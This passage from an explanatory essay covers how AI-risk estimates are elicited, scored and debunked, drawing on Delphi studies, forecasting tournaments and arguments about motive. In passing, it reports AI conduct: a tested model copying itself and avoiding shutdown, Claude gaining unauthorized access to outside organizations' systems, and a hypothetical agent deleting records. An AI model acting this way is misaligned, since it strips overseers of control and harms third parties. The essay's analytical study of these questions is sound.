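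Everyone on a panel should use the same technique at the same point, preferably before the organizer knows who is worried. The instructions should cover pleasant feelings too. A member who has just watched an impressive demonstration, or who owns shares in the developer, should write that down, as should a colleague who has had a sleepless night. An engineer whose reputation depends on AI succeeding may need self-affirmation as much as an auditor who feels left behind.

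A technique used with every assessor may not affect them all equally. In Schwarz and Clore's experiments, naming the source of a mood changed the judgments of people in a bad mood but not those of people in a good mood. Having all panel members do this might therefore reduce the influence of dread on their judgments but not the influence of enthusiasm. The organizer should compare hits and false alarms separately for worried and unworried members. If the technique corrects only one group, the organizer should either add a technique that works on the other group or drop the first.

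## Collecting estimates from experts and forecasters

Panel members can influence one another's estimates when they meet. A senior engineer who speaks first may raise everyone's estimates by saying the new agent terrifies her, or lower them by laughing at the question. A structured elicitation collects judgments in a way that limits such effects.

| Step | What it guards against | What can still go wrong |
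|---|---|---|
| **Everyone makes a first estimate in private** | Conformity, and anchoring on the first figure anyone mentions | People bring their own dread or enthusiasm |
| **Everyone writes down reasons** | Estimates with nothing behind them but a feeling | People may invent reasons afterwards |
| **The organizer circulates estimates and reasons without names** | Deference to rank and reputation | People can still see what the majority thinks |
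| **Everyone may revise in private** | Misread questions and overlooked facts | People may agree too soon |
| **The organizer combines the final estimates** | One person's chance errors | Errors that most members share remain |
| **The organizer scores the estimates once outcomes are known** | Habitual alarm or habitual calm | Some harms are too rare or distant to score |

Suppose five people at the manager's company estimate the chance that the AI agent will cost it a year of orders. They answer 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 1% and 20%. The mean is 4.3%, almost entirely because of the last answer, while the median is 0.2%. The fifth person wrote that the agent has a 20% chance of trying to delete current records. He forgot that the permissions and the backup would also have to fail. After reading the others' reasons, he changes his answer to 0.1%, and the mean falls to 0.29%.

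If his reason had been that the agent can delete the backup too, the other four should have revised their estimates instead. The panelists could not have known which case they were in from the figures alone. If most of the panel dreads the agent, the median will reflect their dread.

Anonymity also makes people less accountable for what they write. The organizer can reduce this problem by knowing who wrote each comment and asking them for explanations, without revealing their identity to the rest of the panel.

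### A Delphi study of 24 risks

In the Delphi method, participants give private estimates with written reasons and receive anonymous feedback over several rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used it with 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. In the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of the earlier answers with anonymous comments, and could change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

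The study covered 24 risks, such as discrimination, fraud and AI-enabled weapons. The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

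| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Negligible** | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| **2. Minor** | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| **3. Substantial** | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| **4. Severe** | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
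| **5. Catastrophic** | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Assuming governments and companies take no new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming "pragmatic" precautions, the experts on average still gave five risks a chance above 10%, and gave none a chance below 5%.

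A $100 billion loss also counts as catastrophic, so these percentages don't represent the chance of a million deaths alone. The researchers first set that threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already do more damage than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to round it up or down.

It would also be a mistake to combine the risks as if they were independent, because they overlap. For example, a race between developers could make cyberattacks more likely. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask about that probability.

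The procedure could not correct for who took part. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and may be most worried about their own specialty. The published percentages are means, which a few very high answers can raise, and the experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime.

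### Severity and "top concerns"

Each expert also chose the three risks that most concerned them. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts) and power centralization (23.5%), both of which were also among the five most severe risks. Overreliance on AI, which includes unsafe use and emotional dependence, ranked eighth as a concern but 20th for severity.

Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations. Experts may have chosen risks that come easily to mind (salience). They picked their top concerns from all 24 risks, including those outside their field, and a teenager who confides only in a chatbot is easy to picture. They may also have cared about harms that the severity scale did not fully capture.

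The scale supports the second explanation. None of its ten kinds of harm covers loneliness, emotional dependence or weakened friendships, all of which an expert might associate with overreliance. The scale also omits harm to AI systems, and the researchers warn readers not to take the low ratings for the AI welfare risk as a judgment that it is unimportant.

Salience may still have contributed. The study's data are public, so a researcher could compare the 111 experts who said they knew about overreliance with everyone else. If the 111 chose it as a top concern just as often, its salience to people outside the field would not explain the mismatch. The ranks are also imprecise because the values behind them are close together. The shares for the five most common concerns ranged from 21.6% to 26.8%, each with a margin of error of about five points, and the mean severity of the five most severe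 risks ranged from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that rewarded people for making accurate forecasts and for persuading others. A Delphi study gives little incentive to do either. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people went through four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months. Some were specialists in threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on short-term questions.

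Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, report that the specialists put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the superforecasters put it at 1%. The two groups were proportionally closer on the chance that some disaster would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, which the specialists put at 20% and the superforecasters at 9%.

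Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They also found that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on long-range questions, where no outcome would soon prove them wrong.

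The extreme long-range forecasts have a more charitable explanation. Someone who thinks the danger begins when AI surpasses people at most tasks could reasonably expect little harm by 2030 and a great deal by 2100. This explanation is weaker if the same person expects ordinary progress in the meantime, and specialists and superforecasters often agreed about AI's near future. It also doesn't explain why strong proponents misjudged what others thought. They may have done so because they mostly discussed AI with people who shared their fears.

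Lack of feedback also hides the errors of calm forecasters. If a superforecaster's estimate for 2100 is far too low, they will not find out any sooner than a specialist whose estimate is far too high.

### Eight weeks of argument between worried and unworried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute organized it in April and May 2023, with only 22 participants. The organizers found the 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists, through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists.

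Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this change had causes outside the project. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

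The team published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, whereas the original report referred to the method's "potential and pitfalls".

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own figures, learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

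The skeptics' figures help explain why. They gave such a finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If no such finding appeared, as they expected, they would have to lower their estimate only to 0.09% to be consistent.

The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for skeptics, 88% for the concerned). They also gave similar chances that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human lives very bad (30% for skeptics, 40% for the concerned). But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2450 among skeptics and 2045 among concerned participants.

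Skeptics and concerned participants disagreed partly about how the world works. Skeptics tended to assume that it changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct.

People with such different starting points can remain far apart even if they reason perfectly from the same evidence. Suppose both groups saw evidence that was ten times as likely to appear if catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, a skeptic at 0.1% should move to about 1%, and a concerned participant at 25% should move to about 77%. The gap between them would grow from about 25 percentage points to about 76. A failure to converge is therefore weak evidence that either side ignored the evidence, though one might expect people who respected each other's judgment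 to move closer.

It is even weaker evidence about feeling, because Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure how afraid anyone was. Dread or complacency could have shaped the worldviews, but so could different readings of history. The skeptics were not necessarily calm, as one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". If people with similar fears can give very different probabilities, a low estimate doesn't prove that someone is at ease. Before collecting first estimates, a future project could ask participants how afraid they are of AI, then check whether the more frightened members of each group give higher estimates.

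Scientists in other fields don't readily change their minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Scoring forecasts

When argument can't settle who is right, the forecasters' track records may help. The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

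In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 for the superforecasters and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 for the specialists. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. If AI had not reached that level by then, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the specialists 0.007.

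One bad score doesn't prove poor judgment, because about one in 43 events with a probability of 2.3% should happen. But over many questions, the average score shows who is habitually too alarmed or too calm. Forecasters also have no reason to exaggerate under this scoring. If a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance, her expected score is 0.16 if she says so, but a worse 0.20 if she says 0% or 40%.

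The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose outcomes were known. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule of predicting no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports aggregating estimates when eliciting them.

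Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but specialists did better on AI. Across the International Mathematical Olympiad and three tests of language models, specialists gave an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. The forecasters expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world got, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

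Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks, so neither worried nor unworried forecasters can cite their records on these questions as support for their views about 2100.

In more recent results, forecasters also expected too little of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow.

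Todd, a writer on AI who was more bullish than most, made the same kind of mistake. In 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. He says he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. This is an ordinary forecasting error that can be explained without wounded pride or wishful thinking.

The many missed forecasts are also not independent evidence of bias, because much of the error comes from one surprise, the continued fast trend. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output and employment. Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, AI 2027, and later raised that estimate to about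 75%.

These results give skeptics reason to reconsider any estimate of danger that depends on slow AI progress. They provide less evidence about whether capable systems will develop dangerous goals or how well society will respond, which participants in the adversarial collaboration also disagreed about. An assessor should therefore revise her estimate for the step of her causal path that concerns AI ability, then work out how much that changes her total estimate.

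### An audience before and after a talk

A public talk can change people's estimates without the safeguards of a structured elicitation. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience.

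Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the audience's median estimate of the risk of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded", so their answers are not forecasts of what will happen if governments intervene.

The median also makes the rise look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, 54 did not change their estimate, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

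The Harvard audience's mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. The median skeptic's estimate in the adversarial collaboration rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which multiplies the odds by 1.2. The Harvard audience seems far easier to persuade mainly because a similar change in odds adds many more percentage points near 50% than near zero.

People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most, by an average of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Newcomers may have learned arguments that experts already knew, or a confident speaker may have frightened people who had no counterarguments ready. Kestin and Soares did not ask people how they felt, so their survey can't separate these explanations.

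There was no control group, and about half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the matched results. Attendees had chosen an event about a book with an alarming title, and some may have given higher answers afterwards because they thought the organizers expected it. People also became more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that they had updated their beliefs, though both vivid stories and good evidence can raise confidence.

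A better test would randomly assign people to hear Soares or an equally skilled skeptic, measure their feelings, and ask for their estimates again a month later. If the two speakers shifted their audiences' estimates equally in opposite directions, the shifts would be better evidence of the effects of persuasion than of the risk from AI.

### Belief and plausibility

"P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Someone who puts it at 50% may have strong evidence on both sides or none at all. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) proposes a way to tell the difference.

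Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. One side in six is known to have a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Plausibility is the probability that the evidence has not ruled out. Two sides are known to be blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The difference, 3/6, is ignorance. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

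Probability in this scheme is the evidence for an outcome divided by all the evidence for and against it. Very different states of knowledge can therefore produce the same probability, and people with the same Belief can give very different ones. Lohn shows how this might apply to the groups in the adversarial collaboration, with invented figures for their evidence:

| | Belief (evidence for) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
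|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Star on the die** | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| **Skeptics on catastrophe** | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| **Concerned group on catastrophe** | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

On these figures, the groups would agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is but disagree on how strong the case against it is and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim the participants thought this, since nobody asked them. To find out, he recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't.

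The answers are harder to combine than ordinary probabilities. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest represents evidence against catastrophe, their combined Belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Neither rule is suitable if both experts formed their views from the same articles, because the second expert adds no new evidence.

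Belief and Plausibility can also be too far apart to settle a decision. Suppose the manager could lose $200,000 worth of records and her evidence looked like the bottom row of the table. If she treated Belief and Plausibility as the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities, her expected loss would be between $100 and $199,700. She couldn't decide from that range whether to spend $1,000 on a better backup, but she could see that testing the agent first could be worth a lot.

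Either figure can mislead when quoted alone. Someone who dreads AI might cite the Plausibility of 99.85% as a forecast, although nearly all of it represents ignorance, and an enthusiast might cite the Belief of 0.05% as proof of safety. A panel should therefore publish its probability alongside both kinds of evidence.

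## When psychological explanations are used to dismiss a view

People who can't settle a disagreement about AI risk often turn to explaining each other's motives. They attribute worry to prejudice against machines and a lack of worry to wounded pride, and they suspect developers of wanting money. Any of these explanations may be true, but whether it gives an assessor a reason to change her estimate depends on what the other person's view is based on.

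### The steps of a debunking argument

A debunking argument undermines a belief by pointing to its cause. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out its structure:

- **Causal premise:** some process explains why a person holds a belief.
- **Epistemic premise:** the process does not track the truth.
- **Conclusion:** the person's belief is unjustified.

If someone flipped a coin to decide whether an AI agent was safe, she would have no reason to trust the result, because the coin would have landed the same way whether or not the agent was safe. If she remembers that her belief came from the coin, she should give it up unless she has other grounds for it. Self-interest and vanity can similarly produce beliefs regardless of whether they are true. Kahane gives the example of a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much.

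The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, anyone who wants to reject them has to find fault with Marx's reasons.

A debunking argument avoids the genetic fallacy only if the irrelevant cause it cites rules out any influence from evidence or sound reasoning. All beliefs have some irrelevant causes. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had had more musical talent, but that is no objection to relativity. Similarly, fear may have first led an engineer to look at an agent's permissions. If she then found that the agent can delete the backup, her belief now rests on that finding. The debunking argument would still work against her if fear had also made her accept a bad reason she would otherwise have rejected.

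Even a sound debunking argument doesn't show that a belief is false. As Kahane points out, both sides of a dispute may have unjustified beliefs. If an anxious engineer and her cheerful colleague each judged an AI agent solely on the basis of their own temperament, their manager has learned nothing about the agent from either of them.

How much the manager should discount a warning depends on what the engineer bases it on. Suppose the engineer lost half her team when the company bought the agent. If she has only a bad feeling about the agent, resentment could fully explain it, and the manager can set the warning aside. If she reports that the agent deleted the wrong files in three of 50 trials, the manager is relying on the engineer's honesty and care, so the resentment is a reason to ask for the logs. If she points out that the agent's account has permission to delete the backup, the manager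 can check the permission herself, and the resentment doesn't matter.

Kahane thinks debunking matters most when people have no further reasons to give and must rely on intuition, as they often do in ethics. People give arguments for forecasts of human extinction, but they also rely on intuition to judge how plausible each step is. A debunking argument can weaken those intuitive judgments without affecting the logic that connects the steps.

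### The charge that the worried are prejudiced

In 2023 the economist Robin Hanson argued in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, published in Quillette, that people "other" AIs, meaning they single AIs out as a group to treat with suspicion or hostility. He attributed this partly to prejudice, because some people recoil from the idea of a metal mind, and partly to a fear of change that grows when people know little about what is coming.

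Hanson also argued that the worst fears were exaggerated. He said that developers will make AIs that think and act roughly like humans because AIs have to fit into roles designed for humans, and that companies test their systems closely because most mistakes hurt them and their customers. He thought that the threat of punishment does more than kindness to stop people from killing each other and seizing property, and that it could restrain AIs too. He took some dangers seriously, including a sudden loss of most jobs, for which he recommended insurance.

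The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has answered the charge. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs it as an argument:

1. Worried people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and seize property, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
2. AIs would be no worse than future humans in these respects.
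3. The greater fear of AIs is therefore arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

Carlsmith replies that the dispute depends on whether AIs would behave worse than humans. If they would, fearing them is no more prejudiced than fearing a neighbour who likes murdering people. He thinks Hanson concludes too quickly that AIs would behave like humans, because an AI trained to do a human job might not have human values, and the law might not restrain AIs that control most of the means of force.

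Carlsmith is more interested in Hanson's claim that even without AI, future humans will have values very different from ours. Values have changed enormously since ancient Greece, and Hanson thinks reasoning had little to do with it. Carlsmith is uneasy about trying to control what later generations value. But he notes that if their values would make the future worthless to us, people who care about the future have reason to worry about humans too, rather than to stop worrying about AIs.

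Carlsmith also gives reason to doubt that prejudice explains the fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most alarmed about AI, does not mind that AIs are made of silicon and is generally willing to care about the welfare of any that can feel. Dislike of machine minds may better explain some of the public's unease, such as the reactions to androids that Ferrari and colleagues measured.

Hanson wrote in 2023 that AIs were not powerful enough to cause harm, but Claude has since gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. Those organizations were neither Claude's developer nor its customers, so the incidents also weaken his argument that the people responsible bear the consequences of most mistakes, though he did suggest extending liability law to cover harm to outsiders. The incidents don't show that AIs behave worse than people, which would require comparing AI agents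 with human workers who had the same access and the same chance of being caught. Even if Hanson is right that many people are prejudiced against AIs, that comparison could still find that AIs behave worse than the human workers, or better.

### The charge that the unworried are in denial

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) answered a series of objections to the idea that machines could think, including the "Heads in the Sand" objection that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope and believe they are impossible. He expected this feeling to be strong among intellectual people, because they value thinking more highly than others do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the objection called for consolation rather than refutation.

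Turing dealt with other objections on their merits. Some people used Gödel's theorem, a result about statements that a logical system can neither prove nor disprove, to argue that machines have limits that human minds lack. Turing replied that nobody had proved human minds to be free of such limits. He also offered a more charitable explanation for the belief that a machine could never be kind, learn from experience or do anything new. People had seen thousands of machines, nearly all built for one narrow purpose, and had assumed that every machine must be like that, a mistake they could make without feeling threatened.

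Recent writers have more often chosen the less charitable explanation. In *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, a late-2025 VentureBeat article, Louis Rosenberg dismissed talk of an AI bubble and "AI slop" as a defence mechanism against losing "cognitive supremacy". His evidence included better models and growing corporate investment. He was right that AI was still advancing quickly, but none of this evidence was about why people disagreed with him. Someone who expected progress to slow in 2025 may simply have made a forecasting error, as Todd did despite his enthusiasm for AI.

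Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, calls three views "cope": that AI is incompetent, that it is only a "stochastic parrot" predicting likely words, and that it will have little economic effect. He argues against them mostly with evidence. For example, he says that if chatbots can do in an instant what took skilled people weeks, they will change the world no matter how they work. He also criticizes a *New Yorker* writer who condemned AI while admitting she had never used ChatGPT. Her lack of experience is a better reason to discount her opinion of AI's abilities than a guess about her pride.

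The label fits doubts about AI's economic effects less well. Mounk conceded that the predicted upheaval in office work and the promised productivity gains had not yet arrived, so people who doubted they would come quickly had been right so far, whatever their motives.

In *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, published in Mind Matters, the lawyer Richard Stevens replies to another of Louis Rosenberg's articles. He argues that denialism means rejecting established facts despite overwhelming evidence, whereas denial is a psychological reaction to something painful. In his view, Rosenberg switched from one to the other without naming anyone guilty of either. Stevens calls this "poisoning the well", or prejudicing readers against critics instead of addressing their views.

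Stevens is right about the missing names. His publisher promotes human exceptionalism, so he may have his own reasons for resisting claims about clever machines, but rejecting his reply on those grounds would repeat the mistake he describes.

The journalist Casey Newton divided commentators into those who think AI is real and dangerous and those who think it is fake. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, says Newton misunderstood both who the sceptics are and what they believe. If Riley is right, a psychological explanation of why sceptics think AI is fake would explain a belief that many of them don't hold.

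Evidence of denial is also thin. *Risk Denial in the Age of AI* (Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson, 2026) reports interviews with a convenience sample of 13 people and no control group. Participants saw only high-risk or negative scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disrupted daily life. They often felt powerless and thought the rise of AI was inevitable, but they also talked about threats to jobs and privacy. Someone who recognizes a danger but feels unable to prevent it is resigned to it rather than in denial about it.

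### Weak criticisms and threatened status

In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of faculty and students at Boston University, explain people's views on AI psychologically but also examine the arguments. They suggest that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei believe their own hype, and argue that incentives also mislead many of AI's critics. Writers, artists and academics may lose work, and cheap machine intelligence could weaken their professional identity and lower their status. According to the essay, the resulting anxiety and anger lead them to accept poor arguments, which their friends repeat to show solidarity.

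Krytyka Polityczna's *Artificial intelligence and the fears of academia* (2026) similarly but more tentatively suggests that scholars may fear a future in which knowledge no longer brings social status.

Kumar and colleagues quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compared asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber, but they offer no measurements showing that people with more to lose make worse arguments. Taxi drivers have an obvious interest in the answer, but they also know a lot about driving passengers safely. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that critics' positions might either distort or sharpen their understanding, that the only way to find out is to examine the arguments, and that motivated reasoning behind an argument does not refute it.

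They examine three arguments, including the claim that language models are too unreliable for serious work. They reply that the relevant comparison is with the mistakes people would make without the models. They recommend checking important answers and using models to inform one's own thinking.

The second criticism is that using AI does great damage to the environment. Kumar and colleagues estimate that a year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, while the average American's activities produce 14 tonnes a year, about 1,300 times as much. They take the long-term concern more seriously, because data centres' environmental impact may double or triple within five years. The 11 kg estimate covers text queries, so it is a poor guide to the energy used by agents that work for hours on a single task.

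They are less certain about the claim that training on creative work without permission is theft. They ask readers to imagine an equally capable AI that had not learned from anyone's art. It would compete with artists just as much, so competition can't be what makes training theft. They add that human artists also learn by imitation, and they think that if developers owe creators anything, it is a licensing fee.

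These replies don't depend on why anyone made the criticism, so a reader can accept the arithmetic about carbon and reject the theory about status, or the reverse. The authors consider loss of skills, mass unemployment, concentrated power and even human extinction better reasons for concern, and they don't conclude that AI is safe.

The essay concedes to the critics that models on their own are "incapable of cutting-edge research or writing", but this is no longer true of research in mathematics, as the Erdős result and the proof of a generalized Riemann hypothesis show. Together, these results weaken the critics' case for dismissing models as research tools and make the worries about skills and jobs more pressing, though neither shows that models can write well.

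The essay may have underestimated AI simply because it described the models its writers had used, though it would be easy to blame their wish to protect their status as academics. The essay itself suggests that many critics know only models that are several years out of date, which is a reason to check the date of any judgment about AI's abilities before looking for a motive.

### The interests of developers and investors

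Some critics also suspect that AI companies' warnings serve as marketing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings help to sell AI, whether or not anyone intends them to, because they imply that the technology is powerful enough to handle office tasks such as email. He accepts that the danger may also be real. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that such warnings distract from the damage AI is already doing, though the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction among people who read headlines about catastrophe. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story imposed by the industry.

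In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) tests the suspicion by asking whether people without the financial interest agree. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 10% or more. Some people have also warned at a cost to themselves. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

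Alexander then asks whether company leaders held the same view before they had a company to promote. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. His current financial interest can't have caused a belief he already held, but it could help sustain that belief, for example by making him less willing to look for evidence against it. People who think AI will be extremely powerful may also be more likely to start AI companies, which would make fear and financial interest correlated even if the interest never caused the fear.

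Alexander's other test is whether the claim would serve the interest in question. A company gains if investors think its product is powerful, but it could lose a great deal if regulators think the product is lethal. Commentators can therefore find a commercial motive for a warning ("it makes the product sound impressive") and for a reassurance ("it keeps regulators away"). If they can find a motive for whatever a company says, the motive is no reason to think the company would have made this particular claim even if it were false.

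Other claims are more clearly connected to money. A developer that declares its own agent safe can sell the agent, and an investor who plays down an accident protects the value of their shares. Someone who has bet that AI shares will fall gains if the public believes the accident was serious.

### Toxicologists and their employers

In other fields, researchers have measured a link between experts' views and their employers. For *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology about the risks of chemicals. Toxicologists in industry thought chemicals were more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did.

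The industry toxicologists were also somewhat more confident than other toxicologists that animal tests can predict effects on human health. But when told that a test showed a chemical caused cancer, they tended to be less confident than the others that the result applied to humans. This reversal is more suspicious than a general difference of opinion, because their trust in the method seemed to depend on whether the result was bad for the chemical.

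A second survey, *Intuitive Toxicology II* by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, suggests some caution. Of 150 Canadian toxicologists, 66% thought an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicted a human's, but only 51% thought a chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans. Only 14% worked for private industry, so an employer's interest can't explain most of the drop. Toxicologists may have had scientific reasons to treat cancer results differently. Among the Canadian public, agreement rose from 60% to 82%, which could reflect dread of cancer.

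The toxicologists' technical judgments were also associated with their gender and worldviews. Neither survey shows that working for industry changes people's views, because people who already think chemicals are safe may be more willing to work there. Either explanation would mean that the group's average is skewed, so the cause matters less than the pattern to an assessor deciding how far to trust the group. The average is only weak evidence that an individual toxicologist is biased.

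### How far to discount a source

A source's motive can justify giving its claim less weight if there is evidence that the motive makes the source more likely to make that claim when it is false. Having a motive is not enough, since nearly everyone who knows much about AI has some stake in it. Better evidence would be a record of misleading statements, a change of view after taking a job, or a standard of proof that changes depending on the result, as it did among the industry toxicologists.

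The likelihood ratio determines how large the discount should be. Suppose 10% of agents are dangerous, and two engineers, one independent and one employed by the developer, have each reviewed many agents that were later shown to be safe or dangerous.

| | Independent engineer | Developer's engineer |
|---|---|---|
| **Calls a safe agent safe** | 90% of the time | 99% of the time |
| **Calls a dangerous agent safe** | 30% of the time | 80% of the time |
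| **Probability of danger if the engineer says "safe"** | 4% | 8% |
| **Probability of danger if the engineer says "dangerous"** | 44% | 69% |

Reassurance from the developer's engineer is weak evidence of safety because she also calls most dangerous agents safe, but it should still lower the manager's estimate of the danger slightly. If the engineer called every agent safe, her reassurance would be no evidence at all, and the manager's estimate should stay at 10%. Reassurance from an interested person would justify going above 10% only if that person were more likely to call a dangerous agent safe than a safe one.

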